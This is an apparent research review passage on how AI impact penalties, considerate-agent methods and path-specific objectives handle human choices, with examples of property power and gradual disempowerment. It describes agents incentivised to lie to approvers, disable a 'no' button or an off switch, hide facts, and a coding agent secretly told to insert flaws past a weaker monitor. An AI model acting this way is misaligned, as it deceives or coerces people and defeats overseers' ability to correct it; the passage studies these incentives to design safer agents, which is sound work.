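Li and Dennis's definition of power, which compares an agent's most harmful action with its usual behaviour, only partly captures this. If the owner of all ten barrels usually gives them away, her power over each household is six hours, the time it would lose if she refused. But if she usually demands six hours of work in return, the household loses nothing when she refuses, because carrying its own water takes just as long. If refusing is the worst she can do, her measured power is then zero, even though she is using her power to the full.

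### Paying for approval

In the publishing example, suppose the agent can offer the approver at most $200, but the approver would rather keep the file private and wouldn't change their mind for less than $300. The approver refuses. If they then lose their second job and can't pay the rent, $200 may be enough. The agent makes the same offer both times, and only the approver's other options have changed.

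A spending cap therefore protects a well-paid approver better than one who is short of money. It also doesn't limit the agent's use of resources it already controls. An agent that sets the approver's working hours might get approval without offering anything, because the approver would rather not annoy it.

Paying an approver transfers a resource and influences a choice at the same time. How much control the payment gives depends on the approver's savings, other income and prospects, and a modeller who included these would already have labelled the approver as a person.

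### The power to exclude and the power to command

Ripstein (2017), in *Property and Sovereignty: How to Tell the Difference*, grants that owners have authority over other people but argues that it differs in kind from a ruler's. An owner can forbid others to use a thing but cannot oblige them to do anything. The owner of the spring may refuse a household water, but if she orders the household to dig a ditch, it has no duty to obey. Ripstein thinks Cohen goes wrong by treating the question of whether someone has wronged others as the question of how their act affects others.

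This seems right about rights and duties, but the thirsty household will probably still dig. A measure of impact has to count that, whether or not the owner has wronged anybody. But Ripstein's distinction does show that such a measure leaves out who is entitled to the water, since a list of states and probabilities doesn't specify it.

Katz (2017), in *Property's Sovereignty*, distinguishes an owner's authority to decide what happens to a thing from the economic power that comes through markets. In the drought case, the owner's authority over her three barrels stays the same, but her economic power goes from nothing to 18 hours a day. Someone who owns a toothbrush has plenty of authority over it but gets hardly any economic power from it. Cohen's famous line is too strong for toothbrushes, but his argument allows for this, since he says that owners have power over others to the extent that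 others need what they own.

An owner's motive may matter too. Katz (2013) argues in *Spite and Extortion* that owners abuse their right when they decide what to do with a thing just to produce harm, either for its own sake or as leverage. *Abuse of Property Right Without Political Foundations*, a reply to Katz, gives the example of a man who puts up a large sculpture to block his neighbour's light. Common-law courts generally allow this because they don't ask why an owner exercises a property right. A model that records only where the sculpture stands also leaves out motive. To apply Katz's principle, it would need to represent the owner's reasons.

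### Competition and different audiences

Hayek thought cases like the oasis were rare, because a monopolist can coerce people only if he can withhold something indispensable. An article in Mises Daily rejects even this exception, on the grounds that refusing to trade is never coercion. It makes the same point about miners in a one-company town, who moved there voluntarily and can leave. The dispute is largely about what to call coercion, and settling it would not change how many hours the households work.

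Competition between owners could reduce the hours that households work for water. If two owners hold five barrels each, either could supply all five households, so unless they collude they will undercut each other until the price is close to zero. The two owners still own all the water, but they get almost none of the 30 hours of work. Now suppose a drought leaves each owner with two barrels. Five households are bidding for four barrels, the price rises back to six hours a barrel, and the owners get 24 hours of work between them. In this example, competition protects the households only while there is enough water for all of them.

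Merrill (2017), in *Property and Sovereignty, Information and Audience*, agrees with Cohen that property is power over people but thinks it works differently for four groups: strangers, people considering a transaction, neighbours, and people who share a thing. A stranger, such as a traveller facing hundreds of suitcases at an airport carousel, only wants to avoid taking the wrong one. A buyer needs to know whether the seller owns the goods. Neighbours worry about smoke and noise, and flatmates sharing a kitchen agree on their own rules.

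Merrill bases these groups on the information each one needs, but they also help show where Cohen's kind of power applies. The traveller loses nothing by having no right to use the other suitcases. Cohen's argument applies mostly to people who have to transact and can't go elsewhere. A neighbour downwind of a factory is in a different position, because the owner's decisions affect them even if they want nothing from the owner. A single number for how much power a thing gives its owner would not show these differences.

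### Offers, threats and removed options

An agent that controls resources can use them to reward people for agreeing, punish them for refusing, or make refusal impossible. Suppose approving a file would cause the approver 3 units of discomfort, while refusing has no downside.

| What the agent does | Value of approving | Value of refusing | Result for the approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3 | 0 | Refuses, 0 |
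| Offers 5 for a yes | 2 | 0 | Approves, 2 |
| Threatens a loss of 5 for a no | −3 | −5 | Approves, −3 |
| Disables the "no" button | −3 | Unavailable | Approves, −3 |

The offer and the threat have the same effect on the choice, since each makes approving 5 points more attractive relative to refusing. But the offer leaves the approver better off than if the agent had done nothing, while the threat leaves the approver worse off.

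The offer, the threat and the disabled button are three kinds of influence. Disabling the button leaves the approver just as badly off as the threat does, but it works regardless of what they want. If approving made them worse off by 10 instead of 3, they would turn down the offer and defy the threat, but disabling the button would still produce a yes.

Telling an offer from a threat also requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. "A barrel for six hours of work" is an offer to a household that has just arrived at the oasis, but it sounds much more like a threat to one that has drawn water there freely for twenty years. Hale's followers and the defenders of markets disagree partly about which of these comparisons is right, and a reward function does not settle that.

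Resources also give the agent a reason to prefer threats to offers. If the approver accepts an offer, the agent has to hand over what it promised, but it doesn't have to carry out a threat if the approver gives in. An agent that maximises reward minus its expenses will therefore choose the threat whenever the approver is sure to believe it, unless its reward counts the approver's loss.

### Losing control without being manipulated

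The households at the oasis have some power because they can withhold their work. Suppose the owner gets a machine that can dig for twenty hours on one barrel of water. As long as she has more ground to dig, she has no reason to trade a barrel for six hours of a household's labour. The households then have to carry water from the next oasis, if it still has any. She has not lied to them or threatened them, and she may not have thought about them at all.

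*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that something like this could happen to whole societies. It holds that economies and states serve people fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because neither can run without human work. The paper considers the need for human work more important, and easier to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. Labour receives about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending, which is about 70% of GDP, depends heavily on what people earn.

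If AI systems can do most work better or more cheaply, firms that keep people in charge will tend to lose to firms that don't. Governments would come to depend on taxing AI profits instead of wages. They would also need fewer soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and so have less reason to listen to their citizens.

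None of this requires AI systems to plot or seize power. The paper's discussion of culture includes AI-generated content that exploits psychological weaknesses, but its economic and political arguments do not depend on such content.

In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may still be well off. If human income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold, people are richer but their share of it falls to a fiftieth of what it was. Shares add up to one, like the rewards in Stavrianos's constant-sum games, so people can lose influence just because something else gains it. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs in an apparently wealthy economy.

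Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is not convinced by the economic argument. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own capital, and AI systems could invest it for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, those wages may fall because it is easy to make more AI workers, and governments could tax whatever is left. Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated in a few people, rather than all humans losing it, unless the AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they don't pursue the goals people intended. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

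This is a serious objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control. It should reassure people who own little much less, because a few owners holding what everyone else needs is Cohen's case on a larger scale. Capital income also depends on the state, just as Jennifer's factory depends on the police. Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the state to redistribute AI wealth only moves the problem, because the government gains economic leverage over its citizens while citizens lose their economic leverage over the government.

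*How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends a form of corporation run by AI systems, answers that humans will keep the power to vote and regulate AI, and could use it to redistribute the gains. But votes may count for less if politicians rely on AI systems to draft legislation and tell them what the law is, as Kulveit and colleagues expect.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It relies on the comparison with oil states but overstates it by describing most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. Those countries are better evidence that people can live comfortably with little say in how the state is run, which is closer to relative disempowerment.

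Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, and show societies sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička points out that people act on what they expect, as when depositors who fear that a sound bank will fail make it fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of AI could likewise provoke major conflict well before AI replaces most workers. Davidson also thinks a gradual process would leave time to understand the problem and respond.

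Both points make an unopposed slide less likely, but much depends on when people respond. Once the machine arrived, the households could no longer bargain by refusing to dig. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. If that is roughly right, people may see little reason to strike while a strike would still work, because their pay will have risen.

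## Do penalties for side effects treat people's choices differently from objects?

Standard impact penalties, which lower an AI's reward for unnecessary changes to the world, treat a person's choice like any other part of the environment. The crudest penalties give an AI a reason to stop people from doing what they were about to do. Later versions take people's goals and beliefs into account, but only if a designer writes them into the model.

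### Where the idea came from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room. If its reward depends only on the box, it will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything else the robot might damage. The paper therefore suggests a general penalty for "change to the environment", called an impact regularizer.

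The simplest side-effect penalty would be based on the distance between the present state and the starting state. Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent with this penalty would resist every source of change, including "the actions of any other agents". A penalty can avoid this by comparing the present with what would have happened if the agent had been passive, but passivity is hard to define. A robot that suddenly stops moving while carrying a heavy box may do more damage than one that carries on. Similarly, an assistant can mislead an approver by saying that the client has agreed to publication and going silent before adding "except for the salaries".

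*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also considers penalising an agent's potential influence, measured by *empowerment*, which is roughly how precisely the agent's actions determine what happens next. A button that cuts the power to a million houses adds only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not. A person who writes down everything the agent does gives it maximum empowerment, even if nothing else changes. So empowerment does register influence on a person, but it rates having a note-taker as more influence than being able to cut the power to a million houses.

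### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separated two choices that a designer has to make. One is the *baseline*, the state with which to compare the current one. The other is the *deviation measure*, which says how far apart the two states are. At each step the agent receives

task reward − β × *d*(*s*; *b*)

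where *s* is the current state, *b* is the baseline state, *d* is the deviation measure, and β sets how much the penalty matters. An agent making an omelette should still break eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. An agent crossing a room should walk around the vase, because breaking it saves only a little time.

One obvious deviation measure is how hard it is to get back to the baseline. But this measure reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* instead:

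*d*(*s*; *b*) = (1/*N*) × Σ<sub>*x*</sub> max(*R*(*b*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

*N* is the number of states, and *R*(*s*; *x*) is how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*, on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (certainly). A discounted version also lowers *R* for each step needed to get there. The formula averages any loss in reachability over all states *x*.

Suppose a file can be private or public, and nobody can withdraw it once it is public. The agent can reach both states while the file is private, but only the public state afterwards, so publication has a penalty of (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2. The penalty is the same whether the agent publishes the file itself or gets an approver to publish it, either by giving a true reason or by lying. If the baseline is the starting state, the same penalty applies when the approver publishes the file unprompted, which gives the agent a reason to prevent that.

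### A person eating sushi

Krakovna and colleagues built a small test of this problem. A dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person, who will eat it when it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and can reach it just as quickly with or without knocking the sushi off the belt.

Once the person eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. With a starting-state baseline, relative reachability counts this as damage, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. A penalty meant to prevent side effects therefore leads the agent to interfere with someone's meal. An agent with no penalty left the sushi alone most of the time. The penalty would be the same if the belt ended at a rubbish bin instead of a person, because the formula measures only the loss of the sushi.

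An *inaction* baseline compares the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. The person would have eaten anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for the meal. But this baseline fails in a second test, where the agent gets a reward of 50 for rescuing a vase from a belt that would otherwise carry it off and break it. The vase is broken in the inaction scenario, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase is intact. After collecting its reward, it puts the vase back on the belt. An agent rewarded for persuading someone to accept an invitation could have a similar reason to get that person to cancel afterwards.

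The *stepwise inaction* baseline asks only what would have happened if the agent had skipped its latest action. The agent then pays for the rescue once, and has no reason to undo it. These are the results for discounted relative reachability:

| Baseline | Sushi test | Vase test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi from the person | Rescues the vase |
| Inaction | Leaves the sushi | Rescues the vase, then puts it back to break |
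| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi | Rescues the vase |

Stepwise inaction can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues fix this by simulating two futures at each step and comparing them. In one, the agent takes the action and then does nothing, and in the other, it does nothing from that step on.

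Lies often have delayed effects too. If the agent falsely tells an approver on Monday that the legal department has cleared a file, and the approver publishes it on Friday, the false belief is already part of the baseline by then. To penalize the agent on Monday for the lie, the simulation has to predict how the approver will act on it, which is much harder than predicting when a vase will fall off a belt.

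### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* or AUP, gives the agent a set of *auxiliary goals* besides its task and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them:

PENALTY(*s*, *a*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, ∅)|

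*Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the most the agent could expect to earn on auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The agent's reward is then

*R*<sub>AUP</sub>(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × PENALTY(*s*, *a*) / SCALE(*s*)

where *R* is the task reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. SCALE is usually the total the agent could earn on its auxiliary goals after doing nothing, so multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten makes no difference.

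In a version of the publishing example with one auxiliary goal, "file published", the approver is about to go home, and the publish setting locks when they leave. If the agent does nothing now, it has a 0.2 chance of getting the file published later, so SCALE is 0.2.

| What the agent does | Attainable value of "file published" | PENALTY | PENALTY / SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
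| Gives a true reason | 0.9 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Tells an equally persuasive lie | 0.9 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Changes the setting | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Disables the "no" button | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 |

The penalties for the true reason and the changed setting differ by only 0.1, entirely because the approver might say no. A clumsy lie that worked half the time would have a penalty of 0.3, less than half the penalty for the true reason.

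No value of λ makes the agent prefer to ask. Suppose the task reward is also the chance that the file gets published. The agent then scores 0.2 for doing nothing, 0.9 − 3.5λ for asking and giving the true reason, and 1 − 4λ for changing the setting. All three scores are equal when λ is 0.2. Below that, changing the setting is best, and above it, doing nothing is best.

Adding more auxiliary goals could give the routes different penalties. If one of these goals depends on the approver's trust, a lie adds to the penalty only if the approver later discovers it. But AUP penalises gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to achieve its auxiliary goals. An approver who understands what the client needs may approve similar files in future, which increases what the agent can achieve. An honest explanation that the approver remembers may therefore receive a larger penalty than one they forget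 by the next day.

Turner and colleagues had a good reason to penalise gains as well as losses. An agent that expects someone to switch it off can achieve more if it disables the off switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. In their experiments, an agent using a version of AUP that penalised only losses disabled the switch, while an agent using full AUP did not. AUP would calculate the penalty in the same way if a timer, rather than a person, were going to switch the agent off.

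They tested the method in five small grid worlds, two of which contained a person. In one, a person paces across the agent's route and disappears if the agent bumps into them. An agent without a penalty walked into the person, but the AUP agent didn't. In the other, a pallet is on its way to a person. AUP with a starting-state baseline blocked the pallet, much as Krakovna and colleagues' agent took the sushi, while AUP with stepwise inaction let it through.

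The auxiliary goals in these tests were random numbers assigned to states, and none referred to people. The agent avoided the pacing person because many random goals give some value to states where the person is still there, and a collision would put those states out of reach. It avoided pushing a crate into a corner for the same reason. This is impressive for goals that carry no information about what matters, but the penalty protects the person only as a movable object.

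### Impact happens to agents

Turner later argued that research on side effects had started from the wrong question by asking how much the world changes. In the post *Attainable Utility Theory*, Turner proposed that people feel an event's impact when it changes their beliefs about how well they can get what they want. On this view, impact happens to agents and not to the world. Rearranging stars that nobody could ever reach would change the world enormously without any impact on us.

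Turner divides impact into two kinds. *Value impact* matters to agents with particular goals, while *objective impact* matters to agents whatever their goals. If all the pebbles on a distant planet turned into obsidian, it would be a disaster for creatures who care only about pebbles, but it wouldn't matter to us. An asteroid hitting the Earth would be bad for anyone on it, including those creatures. Losing the use of their computer would have mostly objective impact on an approver. The lie about the legal department has value impact on an approver who cares whether anyone has checked the file.

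This is a better starting point for thinking about people, because it makes the designer say who is affected. But it leaves out some influence over choices. In the comments on the post, one reader described a taxi driver who is indifferent between destinations. The address a passenger gives determines what the driver does for the next half hour. Turner replied that the driver has learned something but hasn't felt an impact in the intended sense, because they can get what they want just as well as before. The AI assistant that picks a manager's supplier by listing it first, a case that Li and Dennis's definition of power didn't cover, would have no impact on the manager in this sense either.

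AUP also differs from the reframing because it measures what the *agent* can achieve, whereas the reframing concerns what happens to *us*. Suppose the agent deletes an approver's private notes. If none of its auxiliary goals depends on the notes, the penalty is zero, although the approver may have lost months of work. If the agent instead reads a textbook, AUP may penalize it for becoming more capable, although nobody else has lost anything.

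Turner conjectures that badly chosen goals tend to lead to catastrophe because they make it worthwhile to gain power. If so, an agent that avoids gaining power has little reason to take ours. But the conjecture is only about catastrophes, and Turner accepts that an agent could still do smaller harms without gaining power. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) also penalises changes in an agent's abilities, not the abilities it already has. An agent that is already extremely persuasive will be just as persuasive after doing nothing, so AUP does not penalise it for being able to talk people into things.

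*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures harm by human preferences instead of the agent's abilities. The *baseline value* is how good things would be, by the designer's preferences, if nobody deployed the agent. The *orthogonal value* is how good a very simple course of events unrelated to those preferences would be, such as one in which the world's state is random at each step. If the baseline value were 100 and the orthogonal value 0, a robot that knocked over a vase might leave the value at 99, which is harmful but far from catastrophic. Under this definition, a lie and a true reason can differ in value only if the designer cares how people reach their decisions as well as what they decide.

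### Agents that consider other people

Another way to close the gap is to reward the agent for what other people can achieve. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019), an early attempt, has the agent estimate another's reward as the reward it would receive in their position. This works if the two have similar goals. It fails badly in the publishing example, because an agent rewarded for publication would conclude that the approver wants the file published too.

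Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, avoid this assumption by giving the agent a list of possible *value functions*. Each one specifies how well some other agent could expect to do from each state. When the agent finishes its task in state *s*′, it receives

α<sub>1</sub> × *r* + γ × α<sub>2</sub> × Σ<sub>*V*</sub> *P*(*V*) × *V*(*s*′)

where *r* is its own reward for the last step, *P*(*V*) is the probability that *V* is the right value function, and γ is the discount. The *caring coefficients* α<sub>1</sub> and α<sub>2</sub> set how much the agent's own reward and other people's prospects count.

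In a grid world inspired by Minecraft, they tested a related version in which the agents act at the same time. Each of the two agents needs to make a box in a factory that has only one key. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and the second agent loses another 100 if it can't finish.

| Weight on the second agent (α<sub>2</sub>) | What the first agent does | First agent's total | Second agent's total |
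|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

Based on the totals, returning the key leaves the first agent 1 worse off and the second 90 better off, so it is worthwhile once α<sub>2</sub> exceeds 1/90. Waiting leaves the first agent 8 worse off and the second 8 better off, so it is worthwhile only if α<sub>2</sub> exceeds 1. AUP wouldn't necessarily produce this behaviour, since an agent that keeps the key may lose none of its own abilities.

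*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) retells an earlier example that shows how a considerate agent can take away someone's choice. Alice has a garden on the shortest path to an exit, and she loses 20 if anyone walks through it. If the agent gives Alice's losses a weight of 1, it takes the long way round. If it gives them a weight of 10, it also gives up 50 to build a fence, which forces Bob to take the long way too. The formula favors the fence because it prevents a weighted loss of 200, and it counts only Bob's extra steps as a loss to him. Bob might have avoided the flowers if someone had asked him, but the formula has no term for leaving that decision to him.

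The 2024 paper also restates a version that counts what people are able to do. The designer lists other agents' *options* (skills or tasks they could carry out) and rewards the AI for finishing in a state where those agents can still start them. Suppose the approver has two options, approving and refusing, each with a probability of 1/2. Disabling the "no" button lowers the reward for preserving options from 1 to 1/2. Changing the setting lowers it to 0, because there is nothing left to decide. Unlike AUP, this measure therefore distinguishes routes that leave the approver a decision from those that take it away. It doesn't distinguish the true reason from the lie or the payment, because the approver can still refuse after any of them.

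In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) likewise define kinds of side effect by how they affect other agents' agency, and use planning software to minimise these side effects.

None of these methods identifies which parts of the world are people. Alamdari and colleagues also want their agent to consider passive processes "such as climate or waterways", so a river can have a value function just as a person can. They assume that the other agents follow fixed policies, and they don't say how to obtain realistic value functions or compare one person's losses with another's. They note that a designer could deliberately set the caring coefficients so that the agent harms people.

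### Side effects on what people believe

In the key and garden examples, everyone can see the whole situation, so nobody can be misled. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) drops this assumption. An *epistemic side effect* is a change in what someone knows or believes that is not part of the AI's objective. If a robot eats the cake in your fridge without telling you, it changes what is in the fridge and also makes your belief that the cake is there false.

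Their method is like the considerate agent's, but the value function becomes *V*(*h*, *s*), where *h* is everything the human has observed. The state *s* determines what will happen if the human opens a cupboard, and *h* determines which cupboard they will open. The robot can therefore take into account that the human may act on an outdated belief.

The experiment takes place in a simulated kitchen, where a robot cooks first and a human comes in afterwards. The human can't see what the robot did or look inside closed cupboards. The table shows the human's extra loss when the robot ignores them, when it plans as if they could see everything, and when it allows for what they have observed.

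| Situation | Ignores the human | Assumes the human sees everything | Allows for what the human has observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: human wants the dishes | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| B: human wants the utensils | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| C: human wants the dishes, checks one cupboard | Can't finish | 0 | 0 |
| D: wet floor with a warning sign | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| E: expired food in a cupboard | −8 | −8 | 0 |

In the first three situations, the robot that takes the human's observations into account puts everything back where the human expects it. In the fourth, it walks around the warning sign instead of knocking it over, so the human doesn't think the floor is dry.

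In the last and more troubling situation, the robot closes a cupboard because the human would otherwise see food in it, eat it without noticing that it has expired, and get sick. This prevents the human from forming a true belief, that there is food in the cupboard. That is probably harmless in a kitchen, but the method rewards an AI for hiding a fact whenever it predicts that the person would use the fact badly.

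Klassen and colleagues also point out that their method does not directly penalise causing false beliefs. A false belief matters only if it lowers the human's expected reward. In the publishing example, the agent is not penalised for a lie if the approver does equally well whether or not the file goes out, but it is penalised for giving a true reason if that leads the approver to make a choice that turns out badly for them. The penalty for influencing beliefs therefore depends on the results, not on whether the agent was honest. Some researchers would rather remove the agent's incentive to influence people than penalise the effects.

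### Letting overseers keep the score

The most recent extension of AUP replaces attainable utilities with almost any kind of score. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), an agent proposes several actions, and a panel of overseers, such as smaller language models, gives each one a number. The penalty is

Δ(*s*, *a*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*<sub>0</sub>)|

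where *q*<sub>*i*</sub> is overseer *i*'s score and *a*<sub>0</sub> is a cautious default action. The system picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λ × Δ. This is the AUP penalty without the scaling term, and with overseers' opinions in place of the agent's abilities.

Overman and Bayati also adjust λ automatically. After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and adds η(ℓ − α) to λ, where η is a step size and α is the rate of harm the designer will accept. If η is 0.3 and α is 5%, a harmful action (ℓ = 1) raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one (ℓ = 0) lowers it by 0.015, so λ stays level overall when one action in twenty, or 5%, is harmful. They prove that the average loss over *n* actions is at most α plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes that the default action never causes a loss and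 that every other action differs from it in at least one overseer's score.

In one experiment, a coding agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues. The patch it spent the most effort on had a 50% chance of containing a flaw that the experimenters had secretly told it to insert. A weaker model scored each patch in ten calls, seeing only a few files. Always choosing the most thorough patch solved 29.0% of the issues but let flawed code through 55.0% of the time. With a target of letting flawed code through 5% of the time, the system did so 5.0% of the time but solved only 14.3% of the issues, compared with 12.0% for always choosing the cautious patch. The calibration works well, but at this setting it loses most of the stronger agent's advantage.

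The second experiment used text adventure games in which players can lie, steal and betray. Five overseers, including an "Honesty Advocate" and an "Autonomy Guardian", each scored one concern. In one game, the agent's avoidable violation rate was 21.5% without the penalty. With the penalty and a target of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7%, and the agent's game reward was about the same.

A panel like this could separate a true reason from a lie. Suppose the honesty overseer gives 9 out of 10 to doing nothing, 9 to the true reason and 1 to the lie. The penalties are then 0 and 8, the kind of difference AUP missed. But the distinction comes from a language model that has learned what people mean by honesty, and from the designer who chose honesty as something to score, rather than from the formula, which would work the same way if the overseers scored how tidy the code was. Because the penalty uses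 the absolute difference between scores, it can even penalize honesty. If the overseer gave 6 to saying nothing and 10 to volunteering the truth, telling the truth would have a penalty of 4.

The guarantee also covers only the losses that the system observes. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that in practice reliable labels may be sparse, or the labels may come from a fallible judge. If an approver believes a lie and nobody detects it, the system records a loss of 0 and lowers λ, which makes it slightly less cautious the next time.

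## Can human preferences be marked off as a part of the world an AI has no reason to change?

A designer can mark off a person's preferences and train an agent that gains nothing by changing them. But the designer has to decide what to mark, and the agent may still change the marked part by accident. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) make the most explicit proposal of this kind in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They split the state of the world into a *robust* part, which the agent may use as it likes, and a *delicate* part, which it should not use as a means to an end.

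A part of the state is delicate if it is both *subtle*, meaning hard to write a reward for, and *manipulable*, meaning that deliberate action on it can easily do harm. A designer who wanted to reward a news recommender for its effect on people's political beliefs, for example, would first have to decide what people ought to believe. Farquhar and colleagues would rather give the recommender no reason to push those beliefs in any direction.

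### Causal influence diagrams

To work out what an agent has reason to change, they use a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each point in the diagram is one of the agent's decisions, one of its rewards, or some other part of the model. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. Researchers still use these diagrams. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for example, uses them to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

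*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a recommender that earns reward for clicks. The recommender's choice of posts affects clicks directly, because people like some posts more than others. The posts can also change the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. The designers want the recommender to get clicks in the first way but not the second.

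An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if changing that variable is a route by which its decision can change its reward. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain this by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable in question, and the other affects it in every other way. If the first copy makes a difference to the reward, the agent has the incentive. In symbols, it has one over *X* if

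E[*U*<sub>*X*(*d*)</sub> | *o*] ≠ E[*U* | *o*]

for every optimal policy. Here *U* is the total reward and *o* is what the agent observes before deciding. *U*<sub>*X*(*d*)</sub> is the reward it would get if it kept to its actual decision but *X* took the value it would have had under some other decision *d*.

Koen Holtman gave a numerical example in a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021). A site offers a user five links, one at a time, and the user leaves the first time they don't click. They click on a link about cats with probability 0.5. They click on their first panda link with probability 0.4, but reading it changes their preferences, and they click on every panda link after that.

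Five cat links bring an average of 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵ clicks, or about 0.97. Five panda links bring 0.4 × 5 = 2, so the best policy is to show pandas. Suppose the agent shows pandas, but the user's opinion of them is what it would have been after five cat links. The average then falls from 2 clicks to about 0.66. Because the user's opinion changes the number of clicks in this way, the agent has an instrumental control incentive over it.

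We can often find such incentives without knowing the probabilities or rewards. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can have an instrumental control incentive over *X* only if the diagram has a chain of arrows from the decision through *X* to a reward. They also prove that whenever such a chain exists, some choice of probabilities and rewards would give the agent the incentive, though the actual ones may not. Checking for a chain also can't show how strong an incentive is.

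In the publishing example, one chain runs from the agent's message to the approver's belief, to their decision, to the file going public, and another runs through the publish setting. Under the test, the agent can therefore have an incentive to change both the belief and the setting, whether the message is true or false. The diagram shows which variables an agent could use, but not which are off limits.

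### Holding the delicate part still

Let *Z* be the delicate state. An ordinary agent judges an action *a* by the reward it expects when *Z* responds to that action:

ordinary score(*a*) = E[*U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*))]

A *path-specific objective* replaces the response with what *Z* would have done after some default action *a*<sub>0</sub>. In simplified notation,

path-specific score(*a*) = E[*U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*<sub>0</sub>))]

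To calculate this, the designer first chooses the default and predicts how the delicate state would develop under it. The system then simulates the agent's proposed action and its effects on the robust state, but uses the predicted values for the delicate state throughout. The total reward in this simulation is the action's score. Because *Z*(*a*<sub>0</sub>) is the same for every action, no action can score better by changing *Z*.

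In Holtman's example, if the user's opinion is held at its original value, the cat links still score 0.97 but the panda links score only 0.66. So the agent shows cats and gives up the extra click it could have got by changing the user's mind.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to choose the substitute value. The most principled is to simulate a trustworthy policy, such as showing posts at random, and use the value the delicate state reaches. If that is too difficult, the designer can write a rule for how the state tends to change on its own, or freeze it at its present value. In every case, the substitute must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated, or the incentive returns.

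An impact penalty on altered preferences gives an agent a reason to stop a user from developing a new interest, whereas a path-specific objective gives it no reason to encourage or prevent that interest. In *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues write that impact measures "try not to influence" while path-specific objectives "don't try to influence". Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, had already given a reason to prefer the second approach: nobody should want a system that prevents people from changing their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

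### The person on the path

In the smallest test in Farquhar and colleagues' paper, an agent tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A person is standing on the shorter route, beside a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, then the episode ends | Reward 1, then the episode ends |
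| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, then the episode ends |
| Barge | Reward 0, and the person lands in the river | Not applicable |

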